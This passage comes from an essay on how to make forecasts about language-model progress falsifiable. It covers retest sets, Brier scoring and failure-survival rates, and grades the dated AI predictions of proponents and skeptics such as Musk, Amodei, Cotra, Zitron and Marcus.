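Clean tests would still not make the reply falsifiable, because there is always a next model. If GPT-5 fails at something, a proponent can say that GPT-6 will fix it, and then that GPT-7 will. Suppose each new release had only a 2% chance of fixing a given failure. About half of all failures would be fixed after 35 releases, and the proponent could claim to have been right about them. Yet most skeptics could accept a 2% chance without changing their views.

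This is the same defect that persistence claims have, and company promises to eliminate hallucinations share it when they come without a date.

The LessWrong user who retested GPT-4 asked Marcus for new prompts that would make GPT-4 look dumb and would mostly do the same to GPT-5. That would have been a good test of Marcus's view, because it specifies the next model. Proponents who reply that the next model will fix a failure should also specify which model they mean.

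### A version that can fail

The two sides should first agree on a retest set, a fixed list of prompts to rerun on each new model. It has to include prompts that the old model passes, even those it answered with high confidence. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates to small open-weight models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, and found that the old model's low confidence explained only some of the answers that went from right to wrong. In one example, a teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The older version of Alibaba's model Qwen correctly calculated $7,425 a week. The newer version gave $2,925, which is the result of counting the weekday classes for only one day.

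Each prompt also needs fresh variants that nobody publishes until the new model is out, because the original question is nearly useless as a test once the failure becomes famous. In February 2026 someone on the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. Any model trained on recent web text may therefore have seen the right answer many times.

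*The Model Says Walk* (2026) shows how to write better variants. The researchers phrased the car wash question in six ways, changed the distance, and added a control question about walking to a coffee shop. Six of the seven models favored walking to the car wash in every phrasing. Hiding the distance moved all seven toward driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The models apparently reacted more to the short distance than to the purpose of a car wash, an error that *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls salience bias. If a developer patched only the famous question, the model would still make this error when the errand or the distance changed.

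"The next model" needs a specific definition, such as the most capable model that OpenAI offers to the public on June 30, 2027. A newer model isn't always better. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) uses a fixed set of 100 questions. In a September 2026 rerun, GPT-6 Sol solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was two months older, solved 90. That gap is small enough to be luck, but a proponent who could choose the model after seeing the scores would choose GPT-6 Astra, which solved 91.

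Testers should run every prompt several times and decide in advance what counts as passing. A reasonable rule is at least eight correct answers out of ten. A model that gets a prompt right half the time would pass only about 5% of the time, while one that gets it right 95% of the time would almost always pass. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's small Llama model on 2,000 questions and found that running each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes. A quarter of the changes that single runs did show were noise.

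The choice of scoring rule can decide which model looks better. An earlier round of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* gave each model 20 attempts at every question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40, but 15% of Claude's attempts were right, compared with 20% of Gemini's. Stricter grading can also change the size of the gap between models. In one of Xu and Wu's tests, which measures how exactly a model follows instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict grading. When the grader overlooked small formatting differences, the gap was 0.04 points.

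Next, the proponent states a probability for each failure that the named model will fix it. The forecast can then get a Brier score. Someone who gives 90% to each of 20 failures and sees the new model fix 14 of them scores

$$\frac{14(0.9-1)^2+6(0.9-0)^2}{20}=0.25$$

which is no better than answering 50% to everything. The skeptic should state probabilities for the same items, and both should do so for the prompts that the old model passed.

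The score for the whole set then has to include the losses. If the old model failed $F$ prompts and passed $P$, and the new one fixes a share $f$ of the failures and loses a share $r$ of the passes, the number of passes changes by

$$fF - rP$$

Sheng and Lu call $r$ the negative flip rate. In the example with 200 prompts, $f$ is one-sixth and $r$ is one-half, so the change is $25-25=0$. A proponent who reports only $f$ leaves out the negative flips, which cancel the gains in this example.

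Finally, the testers should record whether each fix came from more scale, a new kind of training, added tools or a patch. These have different implications for the scaling hypothesis but can lead to similar final scores. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 did far better on one set of planning puzzles when it worked within a system that translated the puzzles into a formal planning language. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of them with or without that help. Someone who saw only the best scores would think the two models were about equally good at planning.

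Companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether scale or new training fixed a failure. When they don't, scorers should record the cause as unknown, and proponents shouldn't count the fix as a success for scaling. Skeptics who exempt hybrid systems should say before the test which tools would make a system a hybrid.

With all this in place, a proponent could make a forecast that could easily be wrong. For example, they could predict that OpenAI's best public model on June 30, 2027, working without tools, will pass at least 70% of the previously failed tests and their variants and fail no more than 5% of the previously passed tests.

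### How long failures survive

One release may not settle much, and a proponent can reasonably say that some problems will take two or three. The forecast can allow for this by giving each failure the same chance $h$ of being fixed at every release. The probability that it survives $k$ releases is then

$$S(k)=(1-h)^k$$

Suppose a proponent thinks $h$ is 60% and a skeptic thinks it is 10%. Starting with 100 failures, the proponent expects 40 to remain after one release, 16 after two and about 6 after three. The skeptic expects about 73 to remain after three. A failure is about 11 times as likely to last through three releases under the skeptic's estimate as under the proponent's ($0.729/0.064$).

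Some failures will probably remain when the test ends. The skeptic will want to call them permanent, and the proponent will want to leave them out because a later model might fix them. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they count those patients for as long as they were observed. Here, that means dividing the number of fixes by the number of chances models had to make one, including chances to fix the failures that remain.

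Suppose there are ten failures. The first release fixes five, the second fixes two, and the third fixes none, which leaves three. The models had $10+5+3=18$ chances and made seven fixes, so the estimate of $h$ is $7/18$, or 39%. If the proponent dropped the three unsolved failures, the other seven would account for only nine chances, and the estimate would double to 78%. A failure discovered just before the last release counts as only one chance.

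In practice $h$ won't be the same for every failure, because the easy ones are fixed first. That makes it possible to look for a real limit. The table compares two cases. In the first, every failure has a 40% chance of being fixed at each release. In the second, half of the failures have an 80% chance and models of this kind can never fix the rest.

| Releases | Failures left if each has a 40% chance | Failures left if half have an 80% chance and half have none |
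|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 22 | 50 |

Whether or not language models have a lasting limit, the results will look the same after one release, but they will differ greatly after three. Skeptics who believe in a limit should therefore predict that the number of surviving failures will level off, and say roughly where. The prompts must also come from several kinds of task, since a new model may solve all of a hundred similar puzzles or none of them.

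### Planning, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Planning failures are a good test of this reply. Planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal, such as moving packages between cities by truck. Several influential studies had concluded that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested this again on models from several generations. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight areas, gave the models no tools, and used a program to check every plan. They also made a second version of each problem, replacing all the meaningful names with random strings so that a model couldn't rely on knowing what trucks do.

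| Model | Solved out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

For comparison, Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won part of a 2023 competition, solved 234 either way and used a tiny fraction of the computing power.

GPT-4.1 fixed 20 of GPT-3.5's 360 failures, or about 6%. GPT-5 fixed at least 185 of the remaining 340, or 54%. At GPT-4.1's rate, it would have fixed about 19. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump probably came from training GPT-5 to reason. For planning, the reply was right if it meant that later language models would fix the failures, but it has much less support if it meant that making the models bigger would be enough. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 followed a similar pattern.

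Among Google's models, Gemini 3 Pro reduced the number of unsolved problems by 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the remainder by 9%. With random names, the reductions were 28% and 18%. The true fix rates may be higher, because these reductions are net of any problems that only the older model solved. There were some of these with random names, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 28 more problems than Gemini 3 Pro overall but eight fewer block-stacking problems.

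The problems were new but came from eight existing areas, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of these areas despite the random names. For example, it identified the puzzle game Sokoban from the way boxes move on a grid. However, it does not seem to have relied heavily on this recognition, because in the four areas it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with the original ones.

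Nobody appears to have given probabilities for these fixes in advance, so no proponent can be scored on them. People could still make forecasts about the remaining failures. On 45 problems about planning routes for planetary rovers, the three Gemini models solved 6, 11 and 16, while the conventional programs solved 28 to 34. If each release keeps fixing about 14% of the remaining rover problems, nearly half of the 29 that are now unsolved will remain so after five more releases. A skeptic could reasonably bet on slower progress than that, and a proponent on faster.

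Skeptics can also turn to harder questions, such as whether a model can find the shortest plan, since a valid plan may be much longer than necessary. Conventional programs still had a decisive advantage at this when Corrêa and colleagues wrote, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examines how language models do. This test is legitimate as long as the failure is listed as new, with its count of releases starting from zero. The older claim that language models can't plan should stay on the list, marked as mostly fixed.

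### Results that would favor the skeptic

Familiar puzzles with a small change give skeptics better evidence. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles so that each answer became obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color, and the question is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is plainly yes, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

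The models, including reasoning models, did well on the hard originals but much worse on the easy versions. They did better on the easy versions when the researchers kept the logic but replaced the chameleons with soccer fans who change teams. So the models could often do the reasoning, but the familiar wording led them to the memorized solution. This is close to what Chollet's theory of stored templates predicts.

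The problem didn't go away quickly. In October 2025, *PHANTOM RECALL* reported that eleven models were nearly perfect on 25 classic puzzles but did worse than people on 149 rewritten versions. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues found the same thing in *The Riddle Riddle* in June 2026. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models averaged 85% on real riddles and 51% on altered ones, while people scored 51% and 81%. The models did worse on the altered versions of riddles they had memorized better.

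This kind of failure therefore lasted at least a year, through several releases. But the three studies used different puzzles, so their results can't be used to calculate $h$. Fascendini and colleagues also ran all nine models without extended reasoning, which probably understated the models' ability. Their results for Google's models support the proponents, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops between real and altered riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. But Claude Opus 4.6, which was about as new as Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had one of the largest drops.

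A fair retest would run the 30 published pairs and 30 new ones on those models' successors, with extended reasoning turned on. The skeptics would have a strong case if the models passed the published altered riddles but failed about half of the new ones, because that would suggest they had learned the examples rather than how to read the question. The skeptics would also have a case if the failure rate on new pairs leveled off well above the human rate over several releases.

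The test has to include the real riddles as well as the altered ones. People did badly on the real riddles because they took the questions too literally, and a developer could push a model to do the same. The model would then answer every altered riddle correctly but fail real ones, such as the riddle in which Friday is the name of a horse.

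## How well the proponents' own dated forecasts did

Nobody gave odds on the planning failures, but proponents have made many other dated forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates nine predictions that AI would reach a particular level by the end of 2025 or earlier. It concludes that all nine failed, though some failed narrowly and a few of the verdicts are hedged.

### Musk, Amodei and Suleyman

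Elon Musk made the best known of the nine forecasts. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as expecting AI smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Musk named no test. His forecast is only worth discussing if "smarter" means more than beating people at a single task, since pocket calculators already did that at long division. On the broader reading the forecast was false, because at the end of 2025 no AI could do everything a capable adult does at a computer.

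Musk has since moved the date. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". In January 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*, he thought AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be no later than 2027. In April 2024 he had put the event about 21 months away, and 21 months later he put it between 11 and 23 months away. The remaining wait barely shrank, though it should have if he had been only a little too optimistic.

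Musk also said in 2024 that the "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans within five years. Marcus offered to bet on the 2025 forecast but not on this one, because he couldn't tell what it meant.

Dario Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and how to design it.

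Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was wrong by a wide margin. In April 2025 Google's chief executive said AI wrote well over 30% of the company's new code, and most companies outside the technology industry were further behind. In October Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, argued that the figure probably held for some teams at Anthropic but not for the whole company. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so if Amodei meant only their code, he was at worst somewhat early.

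*2025 in AI predictions* judges the forecast false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. That is a little unfair to Amodei, since lines are the obvious way to measure a share of code and the evaluation doesn't name a better one. But the complaint is reasonable. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's time and AI does 90% of the writing. The engineer saves at most 27% of the working week, and less after checking what the AI wrote. Anyone who took "90 percent" to mean that programmers were nearly obsolete would have been badly misled, even if the number had been exactly right.

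Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, wrote in June 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. They weren't, even if "by 2025" means by the end of that year. Six months after that, GPT-5.5 still guessed wrongly on 86% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4.2% in November 2026 is much closer to what he described, but that is only one model. Suleyman never defined "largely", and the same omission made Marcus's opposite forecast very hard to prove wrong.

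A later forecast by Suleyman is worse because nobody could confirm it. In 2025 he said that by the end of 2026 AI would basically be able to take actions over "infinitely long time horizons", but nobody can observe an infinitely long task.

Proponents have also made forecasts as absolute as the skeptics' flat "never". David Patterson, another of the forecasters on the list, wrote in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026, and defined AGI as AI capable of doing all jobs. The forecast is commendably clear, but with less than a month to go, it will almost certainly get the worst possible Brier score.

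### Late or wrong

A forecast with a deadline fails if the event hasn't happened by then, even if it happens later. But whether it happens later still matters to the argument about what language models can do. A forecast is late if the event happens after the deadline in roughly the way the forecaster described, and wrong in kind if the event never happens or happens in a way the forecaster's theory didn't allow for.

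Nobody can show that an event will never happen, so a forecaster could call any failed forecast "late" indefinitely, just as a proponent can always appeal to the next model. A forecast should therefore count as late only after the event has happened, which means Musk's doesn't qualify yet.

In 2024 a forecaster posting as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. None was solved in 2025, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received.

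Then, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, settling a question about 90 years old. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal system. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians and that the result was formally checked in Lean. The proof came about eight months after the forecast's deadline. The model doesn't have "o" in its name, but the forecast was plainly about OpenAI's reasoning models.

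The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved that November, is more famous but fits McLau's forecast less well, because the forecast was about a model solving a problem and a person had a large part in solving this one. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as having found the proof "working with Claude", and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a description of months of repeated work guided by an expert. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof checker and its library, certifies that the 17 million lines of code prove the right statement. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof.

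The Navier–Stokes result has a similar complication. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using both OpenAI's Codex and Claude. OpenAI said its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its public release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The proof is correct either way, but it is less certain how much of the approach the model found on its own.

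Eight months is a large miss for a one-year forecast. Even a forecast made at the very end of 2024 would have allowed only a year for something that took more than 20 months. The result also doesn't show that McLau understood what was coming. OpenAI pointed its model at all six open problems on September 1, 2026, and The Pioneer quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." If people with access to the model didn't expect a solution a week beforehand, anyone who gave 60% for 2025 was probably somewhat lucky to be only eight months out.

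A second forecast concerned Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many academic fields. In 2025 the user @chatgpt21 predicted a score of 75% by the end of that year. The best score reported in *2025 in AI predictions* was 37.2%, by Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, a little over ten months after the deadline. That is only 0.8 points below the prediction, so the forecast was mainly wrong about timing. Comparing the 37.2% and 74.2% scores slightly overstates progress, because Fable 5.2 used tools, and models with tools had already scored above 37.2% in 2025, though none came near 75%.

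The closest miss on the list came from a forecaster known as teortaxesTex, who thought in 2024 that a model about as good as o3, small enough to fit in 256 gigabytes of memory, was possible by the third quarter of 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese company the forecast was about, released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter.

The same event can prove both a skeptic and a proponent wrong. A skeptic who had said that no language model would ever solve a Millennium Prize problem would have been refuted in September 2026, but by then McLau's forecast was already eight months overdue. A forecast that comes true late supports the proponents' view of what is possible but counts against their sense of how long it takes.

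### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters paid to be accurate have often erred the other way, by underestimating progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind about how well AI would do on several benchmarks. For June 2022, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark. Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

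Before GPT-4 came out, an extrapolation from scaling laws put its MMLU score at 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the forecast score was about 8% too low. The implied error rate was about 50% too high, at 20.6% rather than 13.6%. The error rate is the better measure near the top of the scale, where a model that gets 99% of questions right makes a tenth as many errors as one that gets 90% right.

The forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad were further off. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave an average probability of 2.3% to an AI winning gold by 2025. Specialists in AI and related subjects gave 8.6%. When OpenAI's model reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, those forecasts received Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84.

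The people most worried about rapid progress did only slightly better. In early 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded forecasts for the same event. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, while Yudkowsky, who expected faster and more abrupt progress, gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but a forecast of 16% still scores about 0.71.

An event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens, so one surprise doesn't prove the forecast was bad. But the tournament's superforecasters also gave the models' eventual results an average probability of only 9.3% on MATH and 7.2% on MMLU. These misses aren't independent, since one advance in training can raise all three results, but they suggest that the superforecasters underestimated progress on tests of this kind.

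### Scott Alexander's five forecasts

Alexander ended his June 2022 reply to Marcus on Astral Codex Ten with five forecasts. Only the first, which gave a 97% chance of progress that Marcus would admit, can be scored with confidence. Its Brier score of 0.0009 is nearly perfect, but it is almost no evidence of forecasting skill because almost anyone would have made the same prediction.

The best evidence so far on the second forecast, his 66% chance of a model with few or no embarrassing errors before 2030, comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But the questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently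 across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

These figures probably understate how well the models handle text, which is what Alexander was writing about. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it, and 73% of the wrong answers were about visual perception. If that share holds for the best models, which got about 3% of the questions wrong, their errors outside visual perception came to less than 1% of all answers.

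On the other hand, the researchers also chose questions for "shock value", meaning that a failure looks absurd in a system this capable. Such failures are embarrassing errors by definition, and the models still make some. Alexander's forecast contains two thresholds, making "few or no" errors and beating a 10-year-old, and the second is much easier to meet. A current model would very likely beat a 10-year-old on text questions. Whether it makes "few" errors depends on how many questions one asks, so he should say before 2030 which threshold counts.

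The other three forecasts depend on the arrival of something that most people agree is AGI, and have no deadline. Alexander gave 90% to its being a descendant of the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave 66% to that and to its getting there without people deliberately adding a neurosymbolic system of the kind Marcus recommends, and 40% to its needing no further paradigm shift at all. Each of these contains the next, so the differences between them give a complete set of probabilities:

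- 40% for AGI from deep learning with no new paradigm
- 26% for deep learning plus some new paradigm other than Marcus's
- 24% for deep learning plus Marcus's kind of addition
- 10% for something that doesn't descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning in any important way

These forecasts are well constructed because they divide up the possibilities and put numbers on the point in dispute. They will be hard to score, though, because people who already disagree about whether o3 was a hybrid would have to agree on what AGI contains. Even the forecast of no new paradigm is loose. Alexander allowed the eventual system to differ from the AI of 2022 almost as much as the AI of 2022 differed from that of 2015, and researchers invented the Transformer between those years. By that standard, training models to reason may not count as a paradigm shift.

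### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder task that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she assessed the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

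| Area | Task given 80% | By August 2026 | Task given 20% | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes fit for a festival | Not done |
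| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

The olympiad result is the clearest. Every model failed the hardest problem in 2025, but several systems got perfect scores in July 2026. The result for the journal paper is disputed. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with formal proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write it up. She had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, and considers the prediction exceeded in spirit.

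Her probabilities implied that about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones would be done by the end of the year. In August, three of the easier ones were done or probably done, and arguably one of the harder ones, which is about on schedule. Scored on that day, the ten forecasts average 0.22, which is unfair to her because more than four months remained. If AI also managed the party and the short video by December and nothing else changed, the average would be 0.10.

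Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This is consistent with the scores, because a forecast about the end of the year comes out the same whether AI does the task in May or December. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated on such questions and still underestimate how fast AI is improving. Cotra also forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete half the time, and by early March that forecast already looked too low.

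Cotra scored the forecasts herself, and some of her verdicts are generous. The visual novels on sale that their makers describe as almost entirely AI-made probably took much more human work than one paragraph of instructions. She acknowledges this, but counts the task as probably done because she thinks a good general-purpose setup could meet her stricter terms. She was more cautious about the party. One of the AI models judged that it had probably happened without publicity, but she sided with the other, which did not reach that conclusion.

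### Which forecasts come due first

These cases suggest that proponents predict too early a date for AI replacing people, and that forecasters predict too late a date for AI passing tests. Part of that pattern comes from how people choose the examples.

Enthusiasts' short-dated forecasts come due first, so an early check can make proponents as a group look less accurate than they are. If nine people each predict a different year, from 2024 to 2032, for an event that happens in 2028, their average guess is exactly right. But at the end of 2025 only two of the forecasts have come due, and both were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges a related problem, that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive soon. Its nine failures out of nine are therefore poor evidence about proponents in general.

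Selecting surprising successes creates the opposite bias. People quote the 2.3% chance that forecasters gave AI of winning olympiad gold because AI won it, but they have less reason to quote the low probabilities that the same forecasters gave to things that didn't happen. Steinhardt's contest covered two other benchmarks, which get much less attention. On recognizing images altered to fool the model, its forecasters expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%, so they overestimated progress. On recognizing actions in videos, they expected 73% and the result was 75.3%.

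The best protection against cherry-picking is to score every answer to a list of questions fixed in advance. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do various narrow tasks. Their median answers implied that it would manage nine of them by February 2023. It managed ten or eleven, depending on whether you count a Microsoft chatbot then in limited release. The forecasts' Brier score was between 0.21 and 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Moving all the dates 50% further away, or closer by a similar factor, would have made the score worse. Overall, the forecasts were neither too early nor too late, although several individual verdicts, such as whether AI had beaten the best StarCraft players, were open to argument.

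Their good result may have been partly luck. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the researchers predicted that several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them within months.

Some of the difference between tests and jobs is probably real. Cotra made all ten of her forecasts at the same time and by the same method, so the choice of forecaster can't explain why progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations while progress in logistics and video roughly matched them. But five areas is a very small sample. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Organizing a wedding was one of the messiest tasks on her list, and in August AI was still far from being able to do it.

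## What a fair track record would look like

Ajeya Cotra wrote down ten forecasts with probabilities and later graded all of them, which few others in this debate have done. Assessing the others requires someone to collect their forecasts from years of essays and interviews, and the result depends heavily on which forecasts the collector picks and who grades them.

### Dan Luu on Ed Zitron and the futurists

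Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist, argues that generative AI is a bubble built on a technology that has stopped improving. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu has seen. Luu started checking Zitron's predictions after someone mocked them on Reddit.

The Reddit list came from a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, so Luu worried that it was biased. Luu asked ChatGPT for a new list of predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu removed some predictions that ChatGPT had misread, mostly to Zitron's disadvantage, and others that no evidence could refute.

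This was more careful than relying on the Reddit list, but it still wasn't a random sample. ChatGPT's answers probably overrepresent predictions that people have argued about online, and predictions often become famous because they failed. Luu was also the only judge and plainly found Zitron's writing exasperating. Some defenders replied that Luu hadn't addressed Zitron's other claims, an objection that can be made to any hand-picked list but wouldn't work against a random one.

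Luu also dropped near-tautologies. The Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't count this as a success, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. Predictions like this can make a terrible forecaster look excellent. Someone who is 99% sure of something false gets a Brier score of 0.98 for that forecast. If they add 99 near-certainties that all come true, their average drops to about 0.01.

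Luu found Zitron wrong about what the models can do. A Hacker News user, simianwords, quotes Zitron as writing in 2024 that he saw no signs that Transformers could do significantly more than they already did. OpenAI's reasoning models came out after that. Zitron argued in part that hallucinations would not get rarer, which would hold performance at its 2024 level. Luu pointed out in 2024 that a program could run a model's code and send it back for repairs until it passed its tests, which is roughly how coding agents now work.

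Luu found the financial predictions no better. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", and its revenue grew 22% in 2025. He thought Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired, and Gemini reached 750 million. But these misses have little to do with generality. As Luu points out, the models' abilities would still exist if OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt. For the same reason, a crash in AI stocks wouldn't vindicate someone who had said the models couldn't improve.

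Luu treats Zitron's more scornful predictions as if Zitron had been at least 99.9999% sure of them. That is a fair reading of Zitron's tone, but he never gave a number, and he might have named a much lower one if asked to bet.

According to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been*, Luu documents wrong predictions by Zitron up to November 2025, after which most were unfalsifiable or not yet due. Zitron wrote that he had realized it wasn't very useful to "attach things to time". A forecaster can protect a record this way, so a scorecard should also report what share of someone's forecasts were too vague to grade.

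In 2022 Luu reviewed the futurists on a Wikipedia list, so Luu did not choose the targets. Luu read their books and graded the predictions that were definite enough. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning is about average for that group and most like Kurzweil's. Kurzweil kept predicting explosive progress and moving the date, while Zitron keeps predicting that progress will stop. The percentages would be hard to compare with Zitron's results because Luu used different methods for the two reviews. In 2022 Luu read each author until the material became repetitive, and under that rule Luu would have stopped reading Zitron after a few predictions.

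Kurzweil's score also depends heavily on the judge. Luu gave him 7% on a list of 147 predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had given him 86% on the same list, counting 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct".

### David Goldblatt's 2,218 claims

Goldblatt avoided having to choose which predictions to score by including all of them. In March 2026 he published a dataset on GitHub, called marcus-claims-dataset, that covers the 474 posts Gary Marcus had written on Substack since May 2022. davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* reports that Claude and ChatGPT scored 2,218 testable claims against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Its main finding is that Marcus was more right than wrong.

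The weakness is the grading, which no person had verified, as Goldblatt acknowledged in a discussion copied on the site's front page. Claude had graded all the claims from its own judgment and kept no record of its reasons or sources. ChatGPT had separately checked 164 broader themes, mostly against AI companies' own documents, which are unlikely to support the companies' harshest critic. Goldblatt agreed that the result was closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

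Language models may also be unreliable judges. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models rated 1,000 real-world claims on a five-point scale from true to false and disagreed on 63% of them. Many of those disagreements may have been between neighboring ratings, but rating a claim true rather than mostly true can change someone's score a lot.

Goldblatt reported that Claude judged 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations to be supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble to be contradicted. Goldblatt also said that the evidence went most strongly against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus made these claims more often as the contradictions accumulated.

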